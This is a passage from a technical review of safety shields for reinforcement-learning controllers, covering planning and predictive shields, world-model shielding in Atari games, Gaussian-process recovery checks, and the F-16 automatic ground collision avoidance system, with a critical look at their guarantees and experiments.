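The planning shield never had more overrides or a lower reward than the plain one, but the size of the gain varied greatly. With one rotating wall, there was almost nothing to gain. For the two-wheeled vehicle among circling obstacles, the difference in reward was small compared with the spread between training runs, and the difference in overrides was about as large as that spread.

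Averaged over these eight tasks, the planning shield made 21.3 overrides per run and the plain shield made 90.4. These means come from the paper's table and fit the 76% reduction reported in its introduction, but the paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1. The introduction also claims 29% higher rewards for the planning shield. In the table, the plain shield's average reward over all 13 tasks is 29% lower than the planning shield's, which makes the planning shield's 41% higher. Neither percentage means much, because the tasks score rewards on different scales.

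In the five unchanging tasks, neither shield had to step in after training, so any difference in scores must come from what the controllers had learned. With an obstacle between start and goal, controllers trained under the planning shield scored 20.2 on average, and those trained under the plain shield scored −1.8. The controllers trained under the plain shield did slightly better at driving an underpowered car up a hill (85.1 against 81.2).

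The researchers also trained controllers without a shield, using three methods that discourage violations through penalties or limits. None of these controllers earned a positive reward on any task with moving obstacles. They had learned to avoid both the obstacles and the goal.

### The two thick walls

The widest gap in the table is on the task double-gates+, with the vehicle that can accelerate in any direction. Two concentric circular walls rotate around the goal, each with a single opening. The vehicle has to pass through each opening before the wall hits it, and it has little time because the walls are thick.

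Under the plain shield, the vehicle approaches the first opening, the check fails, and the backup controller pushes it back outside, where it tries again. By the end of training, most of these controllers couldn't get past the first wall, and the shield overrode them an average of 239.8 times in a run of at most 500 steps. Overrides often became more frequent during training because the controller explored less and headed more directly for the goal, which repeatedly brought it up against the wall.

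The planner let the vehicle through the first opening even early in training, but the vehicle tended to lose its way afterwards. In one run it spent much of its time trying to pass the second wall, retreated and got stuck before it succeeded. With more training it went through both openings and needed only 24.2 overrides per run.

The same walls hindered the plain shield much less when the vehicle had two driven wheels, and the shield reached a reward of 8.5. Stopping isn't always a serious problem, so how much planning helps depends on the vehicle as well as the obstacles.

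### How much the regret bound promises

Banerjee and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the recovery regret, which shrinks in proportion to γⁿ as the planner looks more steps, n, ahead. The planner calculates the first n rewards exactly, so the only error is in the last term, Q, which is weighted by γⁿ. If Q is wrong by at most B, the planner can overrate its own plan by up to Bγⁿ and underrate the best plan by the same amount. With unlimited samples, the regret is therefore at most 2Bγⁿ.

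With the common choice of γ = 0.99, γ⁵ is 0.95, so looking five steps ahead lowers the bound by only 5% compared with trusting Q alone. Halving it would take 69 steps. If the robot's states can spread without limit, the proven bound is of order nγⁿ, and for γ = 0.99 the full expression falls by about 0.1% between n = 0 and n = 5.

The derivation also compares the planner's choice with the best sequence of any kind, although the planner may only visit recoverable states. The bound therefore holds only if the best sequence stays within those states. For example, the toy car with the 2-step braking check can't exceed speed 2, however far its planner looks ahead, while the best driver would accelerate on a long empty stretch.

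The experiments are better evidence for short horizons. On the two thick walls, Banerjee and colleagues compared plans of 1, 5 and 9 steps. One-step planning did much worse, with more overrides and less reward. The 9-step planner reached good performance sooner than the 5-step planner, but both ended at the same level. This agrees with the role of B in the bound. Once the learned estimates are accurate, a few steps of planning are enough, and a longer plan mainly helps before then.

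### Planning time and the need for an exact model

Planning each override took 0.4 seconds on average, during which a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 40 centimetres. The program was unoptimised Python running on a single processor core, so a faster version is surely possible. But the amount of searching needed to explore a given depth properly grew roughly exponentially between 2 and 9 steps. A designer could treat a late plan as a failed search and apply the plain backup, which takes very little time to compute. This would not make the robot less safe, but it would go back to halting.

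The model must also be exact and free of randomness. In the rotating-wall tasks it includes the motion of the walls, so the planner can time its passage through an opening. Banerjee and colleagues expect their method to extend to random disturbances, as Li and Bastani did for the plain shield. That would multiply the computation, because the search explores about 1,000 states per override and must check that each is recoverable. If every check needed the 1,500 simulated recoveries that Li and Bastani used, a single override would require 1.5 million.

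### Replanning on a grid before danger is close

The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* intervenes earlier. Dyna-Q is a learning method for problems with a limited number of states. It keeps a table, Q, with a value for each state-action pair, and a model of what each action does. It updates the table using both real steps and steps simulated with the model.

The shield is meant for a controller that has finished training and meets surroundings that have changed. At each step it does the following:

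1. It simulates the controller's preferred actions over the next N + 1 moves. If all of them are safe, the robot makes the first move unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it copies the part of the table that covers the states within reach.
3. It updates the copy with simulated steps, replacing every unsafe action in the simulation with a safe one. The copy therefore comes to rate each action by what it would earn with the shield on.
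4. The robot takes the action that the copy rates highest, or occasionally a random one. A last check replaces the action if it is unsafe.

Safety depends only on the last check, so errors in the simulated values can't cause a violation. Unlike Banerjee and colleagues' planner, this shield overrides a move that is still safe when the controller's current course leads to trouble later. This gives the robot room for a detour, but it may turn away from an obstacle that would have moved away by the time the robot arrived.

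The tests used two grid worlds of at most 7 by 7 cells. In one, new obstacles blocked the route that the controller had learned. In the other, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third step. The table gives the robot's average path length, as a multiple of the shortest possible path, and the computing time per step.

| Method | New obstacles | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shield that stops the robot | never arrives | 1.000; 0.75 s |
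| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrives | 1.073; 0.86 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062; 1.15 s | 1.058; 0.94 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046; 1.76 s | 1.050; 0.97 s |
| No shield, retrained in the new world | 1.000; 0.72 s | 1.354; 0.73 s |

At the new obstacles, the plain shield stopped the robot permanently, as in the pillar example. With N = 0, the robot circled in a small area because the old values outside the updated region kept steering it back toward the blocked route. With one more step of lookahead, it got around the obstacles.

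At the gate, stopping was the best correction, because the robot waited until the gate opened and then drove through. With the predictive shield at N = 1, the robot set off on a detour and turned back when the gate opened. The detour would have been better if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later. The shield can't tell these cases apart, because its simulation assumes that obstacles stay as they are. The planner at the rotating walls could make this kind of distinction only because its model contained the walls' future positions.

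This example also shows why the shield updates a copy of the table instead of the table itself. If the closed gate had permanently lowered the values along the short route, the robot might not have returned to that route. The retrained controller had this problem and took 13 steps from one starting cell, four more than the shielded controller.

The paper argues that the shield finds the best safe behaviour if the model is complete, the obstacles stand still and the lookahead covers every cell the robot can reach. With a shorter lookahead, the robot can get caught in loops, and an occasional random action is meant to free it. Obstacles that move unpredictably are even harder to handle. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of either grid, and a shield with a hard guarantee would have to avoid all of them. The computing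 time is also high for worlds this small. The paper doubts that the tree search of Banerjee and colleagues would remain feasible with long horizons and many state variables.

### The nearest safe action, a new proposal or a later switch

The filters of Wabersich and Zeilinger apply the safe action closest to the proposed one. This works well if the proposal was nearly right. At the pillar, though, the safe action closest to driving straight on may be doing so more slowly, in which case the robot halts in the same place.

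Choosing the closest action also makes learning harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a problem it calls action aliasing, in which many unsafe proposals have the same closest safe action. They all earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell which proposals were closer to being safe. A common remedy is a training penalty that grows with the distance between the proposal and its replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest choosing an action slightly inside the safe set instead of on its edge. In their benchmarks, substituting some other safe action worked better than taking the closest one. They left open how much the choice of substitute matters, but the results at the rotating walls suggest that it can matter a great deal.

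During training, a shield can also reject an action and have the controller propose another. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) describes a shield that accepts an action only if a planner finds a way back from the next state to the current one. Otherwise, the controller draws a new action at random from those it favours, and the run ends after a set number of failures. The method needs no list of unsafe states, but it assumes that the system can never leave an unsafe state. On a cart-pole, the controller violated the limits in 77% of its training runs without the shield and in none with it, and the final reward was about the same. Ending the run is easy in a simulator, but a robot at work would have to return through its earlier states.

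*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that Bastani's check can override a learned controller that would have reached safety on its own, because it tests only whether the backup controller could take over after one step. A method called gatekeeper instead simulates runs in which the backup takes over after different lengths of time, and lets the learned controller continue if any of these runs is safe to the end.

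Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated hallway with a recess. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot can hide in the recess or try to reach the goal before the obstacle returns. Bastani's shield and a filter that applies the nearest safe action both sent the robot back to the recess whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then drove to the goal. Gatekeeper left the controller in control for 87.5% of the steps, compared with 55.3% for Bastani's shield and 28.8% for the nearest-action filter.

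These figures come from only five trials, but a second test, on a simulated motorway, gave a similar ranking. Although the car's own lane was clear, the other two filters made it change lanes because their checks depended on the backup manoeuvre. Gatekeeper let it stay in its lane. Gatekeeper tries many switching times, so its check in the hallway test took 10.9 milliseconds, about eight times as long as Bastani's. Running the simulations in parallel cut this to 1.3 milliseconds. If the longest simulated run is too short, gatekeeper behaves almost exactly like Bastani's shield.

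## Looking ahead with a learned model

The planner at the rotating walls had an exact model of how the walls would move. For many machines, nobody can write such a model and no emulator exists. A shield can still look ahead if it learns to predict from recorded experience, but unlike an exact emulator, it will get some predictions wrong. Data on the crashes it has to predict also become scarce, because the experience comes from a controller that the shield is meant to keep out of danger.

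### Sampling imagined futures

He and colleagues' method, latent shielding, builds on Dreamer, a learning program that trains a neural network called a world model. An image in their grid world consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. The world model compresses it, together with a summary of earlier images, into a latent state of 230 numbers. One part of the network computes the latent state using the newest image, and another part predicts it without that image. Training brings the two results closer together, and afterwards the model can run ahead for several steps without any images. He and colleagues add an output that predicts whether a latent state is unsafe, and they train it on recorded states with safety labels.

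The shield checks a proposed action as follows:

1. It imagines several runs that begin with the proposed action and continue with the controller's own choices, plus a little random noise.
2. It counts the runs that contain a state predicted to be unsafe.
3. If their share exceeds a threshold, it tries other actions until one passes. If none does, it takes a random action.

The exact emulator search passed an action as soon as it found one safe continuation. This check instead estimates how often the controller would crash if it continued without a shield, so the result depends on the controller as well as the state. Take the toy car at (14, 4) with a controller that always holds its speed. Holding leads to (10, 4), which is safe because a car at speed 4 needs a gap of only 6. But holding for three more steps ends in a crash at (−2, 4), so a 3-step check rejects the action. At (9, 4), a 2-step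 check is enough to reject holding, which the 2-step search wrongly passed. But if the controller would hold once and then brake, the 2-step check also passes the action, because the crash comes one step after the check ends.

He and colleagues tested the shield in two kinds of simulated world. In one, a grid, the controller had to reach targets and avoid red squares. In the other, a car had to drive to the edge of a cliff without going over, and its controls sometimes stuck and repeated the previous action. The table gives averages over five trained controllers for no shield, the latent shield and exact search, in that order.

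| World | Violations in training | Violations per test run | Reward per test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2,306 / 1,262 / 0 | 2.25 / 0.30 / 0 | 13,148 / 15,067 / 12,468 |
| Changing grid | 15,309 / 14,018 / 0 | 33.7 / 4.50 / 0 | 6,825 / 8,084 / 1,938 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 / 58 / 24 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 10.8 / 8.6 / 10.5 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 / 92 / 80 | 0.54 / 0.18 / 0.22 | 6.6 / 8.1 / 7.1 |

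The latent shield reduced violations after training by about 87% on both grids. During training, it reduced them by 45% on the fixed grid and only 8% on the changing one. The learner also received a penalty for every violation and override, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this penalty from the shield's.

The shield looked ahead only 2 steps on the grids and 6 at the cliff. At the cliff, it sampled 10 futures and overrode the proposed action if at least two of them (more than 15%) contained a violation. With so few samples, an action that leads to a crash with probability 0.2 would pass about 38% of the time even if the model were perfect (0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.38).

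### A trained safe policy and a safety critic

Goodall and Belardinelli's approximate model-based shielding samples 512 futures and hands control to a safe policy when the check fails. The safe policy is a second neural network, trained on imagined runs to minimise predicted violations, ignoring the reward. A designer who already has a trusted backup controller, such as one that brakes, can use that instead.

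Their rollouts stop after 15 steps, or one second of an Atari game at four frames per step, because the model's errors accumulate. To look further ahead, they train a safety critic, a network that estimates the cost still to come if the learned controller carries on from a given state. A violation costs C = 10, and the discount factor γ applies to costs as it did to rewards. The check adds the critic's estimate at the end of each rollout, which extends the intended horizon from H = 15 to T = 30 steps. In Python, with `world_model` returning a randomly drawn next state, it might look like this:

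```python
def passes(state, proposal, m, limit, margin):
    safe_runs = 0
    for _ in range(m):
        s, cost, weight = world_model(state, proposal), 0, 1
        for _ in range(H - 1):
            cost += weight * predicted_cost(s)
            weight *= gamma
            s = world_model(s, learned(s))
        cost += weight * min(critic_1(s), critic_2(s))
        if cost < C * gamma ** (T - 1):
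            safe_runs += 1
    return safe_runs / m >= 1 - limit + margin
```

A violation within T steps gives a run a discounted cost of at least C · γᵀ⁻¹, so a run with a lower cost contains no violation in those steps. This reasoning holds if every predicted cost is exactly 0 or C, but a critic returns an average. With the γ of 0.997 used for Atari, the cutoff is about 9.2 out of a possible 10. If the controller has an 80% chance of crashing soon after the rollout ends, an accurate critic returns about 8, and the run counts as safe. Beyond the first 15 steps, the check therefore detects only violations that are nearly certain.

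The check uses the lower of the two critics' estimates to avoid overestimation. This reduces needless overrides but makes the check more likely to pass unsafe actions.

The Atari experiments permit a violation probability of 0.1 and use a margin of 0.09 for errors in the estimate. At least 99% of the imagined futures must then be safe, so an action passes with at most 5 bad futures out of 512. Goodall and Belardinelli point out in an earlier version that the margin could also be used to lower the required share of safe futures. Lowering it to 81% would avoid needless overrides but let more dangerous actions through.

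### How many futures are enough

The estimate can be wrong because the sampled futures don't represent the model's predictions well, or because the model itself is inaccurate. Sampling more futures reduces only the first error.

Let ε be the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, bounds the chance that m samples miss the true probability by ε or more:

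chance of a miss ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, this is 5.30 / 0.0162, or 328 futures, assuming a perfect model. For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli reserve half of ε for the model's error. This halves the permitted sampling error and so quadruples the required number of futures, to 1,309.

They nevertheless used 512, citing a bound that covers only overestimates of safety. They put the chance of failure at 0.01, while their earlier paper gives about 0.1 for the same settings. A direct calculation gives a much lower chance than either. Suppose the true violation probability is at the limit of 0.1, and the model errs by half the margin and predicts 0.055. On average, 512 futures then contain 28 violations, and the chance of seeing 5 or fewer is less than one in a million. Sampling error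 is therefore negligible here, leaving only the model's error.

### Why a longer rollout can be worse

Suppose the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most α. Compared side by side from the same starting state, a real run and a predicted run separate with probability at most α at each step, so the chance that they separate within n steps is at most nα. The predicted risk is therefore off by at most nα. For this bound to keep the error within 0.045 over 30 steps, α must be at most 0.0015.

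The published theorem permits twice this value, 0.003, because its proof averages the error over all the steps. That limit is too generous, because a model could wrongly predict a 0.003 chance of a crash at every step of a perfectly safe run. Over 30 steps, the false risk would add up to 1 − 0.997³⁰ ≈ 0.086, almost the whole margin. If 99% of futures have to be safe, as in the Atari tests, this model would pass the safe run with a horizon of 3 steps (0.997³ ≈ 0.991) but reject it with a horizon of 4 (0.997⁴ ≈ 0.988), and each further step would make the check worse.

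Errors can also build up in the dangerous direction. Suppose a learned model of the toy car predicts that braking lowers the speed by 1.1 per step, when the true figure is 1. After one step, the predicted gap is wrong by only 0.1. But the speed error grows at every step, and each step adds the new speed error to the gap error. A car at speed 10 needs a gap of 45 to stop, but the model predicts 40.5. At a gap of 42, the car will crash even if it brakes at every step, but the model predicts that it will stop with 1.5 to spare.

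Short rollouts don't solve this, because they miss states where a crash is already unavoidable but happens after the rollout ends. The safety critic is a compromise that replaces the later steps with a single learned estimate. But it trains on imagined runs from the same world model, so it can learn that model's mistakes, and the theorem doesn't cover the critic's errors.

Meeting the requirement on α takes a lot of data. For a system with a finite number of states, Goodall and Belardinelli give a formula for how many times the learner must try each action in each state. With four actions, four possible next states, α = 0.0015 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 57 million. This is a worst-case figure, but their entire Atari training run had only 10 million steps. For Atari, they rely on the world model's training objective, which reduces a related measure of error. Nobody has measured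 whether the resulting error is small enough, so the 512 samples don't give the Atari shield a guarantee.

### Five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli compared three versions of a controller trained with DreamerV3, a later member of the Dreamer family. One had no shield, one had the approximate shield, and one had a violation penalty that adjusted automatically during training. The games used sticky actions, which made them partly random. The table gives total violations during training and the best score in any single game, in the order no shield, shield, penalty.

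| Game | Violations in training | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 / 12,638 / 16,802 | 14,738 / 44,467 / 19,832 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 / 66,248 / 359,018 | 24 / 24 / 24 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 / 132,147 / 174,217 | 2,369 / 2,367 / 2,365 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 / 10,936 / 567,559 | 97,000 / 117,200 / 97,200 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 / 40,147 / 64,679 | 4,860 / 145,550 / 1,940 |

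The shield reduced violations in every game, by as little as 21% in *Enduro* and as much as 97% in *Kung-Fu Master*. In *Enduro*, a racing game, two older methods that use neither a world model nor a shield had even fewer violations than the shielded agent (108,000 and 129,012). Goodall and Belardinelli have no clear explanation for this.

Each entry comes from a single training run, so much of the thirtyfold difference in the *Seaquest* score may be due to chance. In Goodall and Belardinelli's earlier test with DreamerV2, shielding reduced violations in *Seaquest* from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040. As they acknowledge, playing well and playing safely also largely coincide in these games, so a shield is more likely to raise the score here than in a task that rewards risky actions.

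Many violations remain, even by the shield's own standard. If each stretch of 30 steps had a 0.1 probability of a violation, about 33,000 stretches in 10 million steps would contain one. Three of the five games have more violations than that, although a single mishap can count as a violation at several steps in a row.

### Before the model has learned to predict

A world model and the part that labels states as unsafe both start with random settings. If the labelling part marks every state as unsafe, the shield rejects every proposed action and can keep the controller from collecting the experience that would correct the labels. He et al. therefore introduced their shield in stages. On the grids, the shield was off for the first 10 episodes, then on in every third episode until episode 20, every second episode until episode 30, and every episode after that. On the fixed grid, controllers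 trained with this schedule earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than controllers shielded from the start.

This approach leaves the controller unprotected for a period. He et al. accept that a controller must visit unsafe states to learn which states are unsafe, unless it can train on other data first. Their results also suggest that too much protection harms the model. The controllers with the exact search never entered a red square, which may be why their world models predicted future images less accurately.

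Goodall and Belardinelli keep their shield on throughout training, but they warn that it offers few guarantees early on. The safe policy, like the other learned components, is still untrained then, so even a correct override may hand control to a network that acts almost at random.

### Uncertainty bands around a recovery

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near recorded data and grows with distance from it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses this property to make Bastani's recovery check work when the dynamics are unknown.

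For each of the N steps of the simulated recovery, the shield computes an average prediction and a region around it that should contain the true state. The proposal passes if all these regions lie within the safe limits and the last one lies inside the backup controller's invariant set.

Suppose that a pole may lean by at most 0.15 radians and that the model predicts a lean of 0.10. For a permitted risk of 10⁻⁵, the band extends 4.26 standard deviations from the prediction. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the band ends at 0.143 and the prediction is acceptable. If the model has seen less data and the standard deviation is 0.015, the band ends at 0.164, so the shield overrides the action even though the predicted lean is the same. Control then passes to a backup that works from the first step.

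Computing the bands directly also avoids a sampling problem. If a recovery fails with probability ε, the chance that K sampled recoveries all succeed is (1 − ε)ᴷ. To bring this below δ, a shield needs about

K = ln(1/δ) / ε

samples. For ε = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 0.01 that is about 460,000 for a single check. (Goodall gives 46,000, which fits a risk of 10⁻⁴.) With a Gaussian process, a stricter limit only makes the bands wider and takes no extra computation.

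Goodall proves that the probability of any violation in a run is at most the sum of the risks permitted at each step. The proof has several conditions:

- The designer supplies a linear backup controller and an invariant set that is correct for the real system, including its disturbances. The shield learns the dynamics, but this set has to be right beforehand.
- The dynamics are smooth, and the disturbances have a known limit.
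- The model's stated uncertainty is honest, so that its errors really stay within a known multiple of it.
- The predicted states follow a bell curve closely enough for the bands to be accurate.

The risk of 10⁻⁵ at 4.26 standard deviations also applies to only one limit at one step. A recovery has to respect several limits for N steps, so its total risk can be several times larger.

The experiments covered ten simulated tasks with five training runs each. Goodall compared the shield with Bastani's shield and Banerjee and colleagues' planning shield, both of which used an exact model and faced no disturbances. Goodall also compared it with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a training method that limits the average number of violations and uses no shield. The table shows the average reward in four tasks. The three shields had no violations in these tasks at the end of training. The last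 column gives CPO's probability of a safe run.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Bastani's shield | Planning shield | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (0.980) |
| Underpowered car on a hill | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.939) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (0.976) |

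Among the methods that were always safe, the Gaussian-process shield earned the most reward in five of the ten tasks and tied for the most in two others, though some of its leads were small compared with the spread between runs. Safety can greatly reduce reward. On the cart-pole, CPO earned about five times as much as the shield but failed in 2% of runs.

The perfect safety record applies only to the end of training. Violations occurred early on because the model's uncertainty estimates were not yet accurate, so the third condition above did not hold. The learned controllers remained unsafe without the shield.

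The hopping robot has 11 state variables and was supposed to move forward. The backup controller could only hold it near one posture, and the shield intervened at every step. The robot collected the full bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps but no reward for hopping. Goodall attributes this to the small invariant set and the simple backup controller, and expects the Gaussian process to become too demanding beyond about 20 state variables. The computation per check grows in proportion to N, and a shield that runs at every step takes up most of the training time.

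### Rules that depend on the past

Some safety rules apply to a sequence of states rather than a single one. In *Seaquest*, a rule might require the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Whether the submarine is breaking the rule depends on when it picked up the diver, which the current screen doesn't show. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) handle such rules with an automaton, as the precomputed shield for the water tank did. For the diver rule, the automaton is a counter with 31 states.

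RECREG trains a safe policy that minimises the probability of ever violating the rule. It allows an action if the risk of taking it and then following the safe policy is small enough. Approximate model-based shielding rejected holding speed at (14, 4) because it assumed that the learned controller would keep choosing the actions afterwards. RECREG would allow it, with full braking as its safe policy. As the safe policy improves, RECREG permits more actions. The learner gives every rejected proposal a value of zero, which removes the incentive to keep proposing rewarding actions that the shield blocks.

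The risks the shield permits at each step must add up to no more than the total, ε, so over a run of unlimited length they must shrink. One suitable sequence permits 6ε / (π²(t+1)²) at step t. With ε = 0.01, the shield may accept a risk of about 0.006 at the first step but only about 6 in a billion at step 1,000. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total risk then stays within ε. Strictly, any risk the safe policy carries from the starting state is extra, so the total could approach 2ε.

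For their experiments, they describe a less restrictive budget, in which the shield subtracts only the risk of an immediate violation after each step and carries the rest forward. This still closes the loophole in the earlier four-step example, where any crash follows action B immediately. If B instead risked leading to a state where a crash was unavoidable but several steps away, the shield would subtract nothing at first, and the controller could apparently take B again whenever it had avoided that state.

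### Learning the transition probabilities during training

RECREG can obtain the risk of an action in three ways, and the guarantee depends on which one it uses.

| Mode | Source of the risk | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | From the first step |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated by counting what followed each action | With high probability, after enough trials of every action in every state |
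| Model-free | A table of risks learned directly from experience | In the limit of unlimited training |

All three modes assume that some finite horizon H\* is long enough to reveal any excessive risk. The model-based mode is a probabilistic shield that changes as the counts accumulate. The number of trials it needs for each state-action pair is of the order of

(H\*/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A||S|/δ)

where ε′ is the permitted error in the risk, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The square comes from the accumulation of errors. Over H\* steps, the error per step must stay below ε′/H\*, and estimating a probability ten times as accurately takes a hundred times as many trials. Doubling the horizon therefore quadruples the amount of data. The automaton doesn't add to it, because the designer already knows how the automaton moves. For 100 states, a horizon of 20 and an error of 0.01,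 the formula gives 400 million trials per pair even without the logarithm and an unstated constant factor.

Until then, the shield assigns no risk to an action that has never yet gone wrong. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues correct this weakness with their intervals.

In the experiments, RECREG did much better than the worst case suggests. Over ten training runs per task, on small grid worlds, control tasks and a version of Pacman, the shield reached the required safety level by the end of training in almost all cases. The exceptions were mostly tasks with many states, where the agent rarely visited some pairs. These results again describe the final episodes and give little information about violations earlier in training.

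Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with an earlier shield that, like the interval-based one, makes the controller divide a risk budget among the possible next states. RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid with bombs. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to the many extra choices the learner has to make when dividing the budget. Each shield narrowly missed the required safety in one task (0.951 against a required 0.96, and 0.985 against 0.99), but both shortfalls are within the measurement uncertainty.

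For *Seaquest*, RECREG estimates risks from runs imagined by DreamerV3's world model, so its guarantee again depends on the model's accuracy, which nobody has established. Over five training runs with each of two rules, it earned more reward than approximate model-based shielding and kept the violation rate low. One rule required the agent to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. A controller without a shield also rarely broke this rule, because obeying it is close to ideal play.

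## A system in service: automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The experiments described so far ran in simulators, but the US Air Force has used the same kind of lookahead check in F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly simulates a recovery manoeuvre over a stored map of the terrain, and takes control just before it would be too late to avoid hitting the ground. It overrides a human pilot instead of a learned controller.

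Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have fainted in a tight turn, lost their sense of which way is up or concentrated too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) also counts cases in which a pilot flies into a position such as a closed canyon, where no reaction can help and the aircraft is in a doomed state, in the sense used for the toy car.

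*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot fainted in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 went into a dive. It fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while his instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover. At about the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

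### From the current state to a recovery

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a NASA presentation, sets out the cycle that the system runs through:

1. It reads the aircraft's position and motion from the existing navigation equipment. It needs no extra sensors.
2. It simulates a recovery in three phases: a delay before the manoeuvre starts, the manoeuvre itself and the climb that follows. The model takes account of the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.
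3. It scans the stored terrain around the predicted path and keeps only the highest point in each band of distance. This turns the landscape into a simple profile of heights.
4. It compares the path with the profile. If the path comes too close, it commands the manoeuvre.

Keeping the highest point is a cautious simplification, because the system treats a peak slightly to one side as if it lay straight ahead.

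The manoeuvre is always the same. The aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, which means that the wings produce a lift of five times the aircraft's weight. A simplified calculation gives the height this takes. Suppose the wings are already level and the aircraft dives at a constant speed v, at an angle γ below the horizon. With a lift of n times the weight, the flight path turns upward at a rate of g(n − cos γ)/v, while the aircraft descends at v sin γ. Adding up the descent until the path is level gives

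height lost = (v²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)).

At 400 knots (206 metres per second), in a 45-degree dive with n = 5, the aircraft loses about 305 metres of height during the pull-up. Each second of delay before the pull-up adds another 146 metres to the height lost. The height lost in the pull-up itself grows with the square of the speed, as the toy car's stopping distance does. A real aircraft also needs time to roll and to build up to 5 g, and its speed changes during the manoeuvre, so the system simulates the recovery instead of using a formula.

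Auto GCAS holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that clears the terrain, then immediately returns control. Engineers call such a safeguard latched because it keeps control until a separate release condition is met. Bastani's shield, by contrast, checks a new proposal after every step. The pilot can interrupt the Auto GCAS manoeuvre at any time or add to it. According to Lockheed Martin, the student over Arizona regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. A disoriented pilot can also start a recovery manually.

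### Why preventing the crash comes third

The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, even though it puts the system's purpose last.

Avoiding harm comes first because a system with this much authority can itself cause a crash. If the navigation equipment wrongly indicated that the aircraft was upside down, the recovery manoeuvre could roll it upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore tests its inputs and does not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed and when the nose points too far above the direction of flight.

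If Auto GCAS has unreliable data, the pilot keeps control, whereas Bastani's shield hands control to the backup controller when a check fails for any reason. To avoid wrong overrides, the designers of Auto GCAS accepted that it would sometimes let an unsafe action through. This is reasonable when the primary controller is a trained pilot who can usually see the ground.

The second requirement protects both the pilot's mission and the system's usefulness. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, and that unnecessary manoeuvres can distract or disorient them. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. As a hypothetical example, a system that could prevent 98% of crashes but is off half the time would prevent 49%, fewer than a system that could prevent 90% and stays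 on.

### An interval of 1.5 seconds

To avoid interfering, the system has to wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. A 1995 study measured when pilots do this. Pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They rated the timing and their own anxiety afterward.

The researchers expressed the results as time available, the number of seconds a recovery can be delayed before its path would just touch the ground. They set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than this does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would have acted earlier. Skoog prefers time to distance because the same number of seconds means much the same thing in a shallow dive and a steep one.

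The system therefore has to act between 1.5 seconds and zero, late enough not to annoy the pilot but early enough to prevent a fatal crash. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft lost more than 900 feet per second on average, or more than 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. Errors in the navigation, the terrain data and the autopilot all have to fit within this margin, and one aim of the flight tests was to measure each of them.

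If the errors are too large for the interval, no setting can satisfy both requirements, and the ranking determines which one is relaxed. Pilots can make a similar choice between two modes. The normal mode has safety buffers that suit most flights, and another uses smaller buffers for flying close to the ground but gives less protection.

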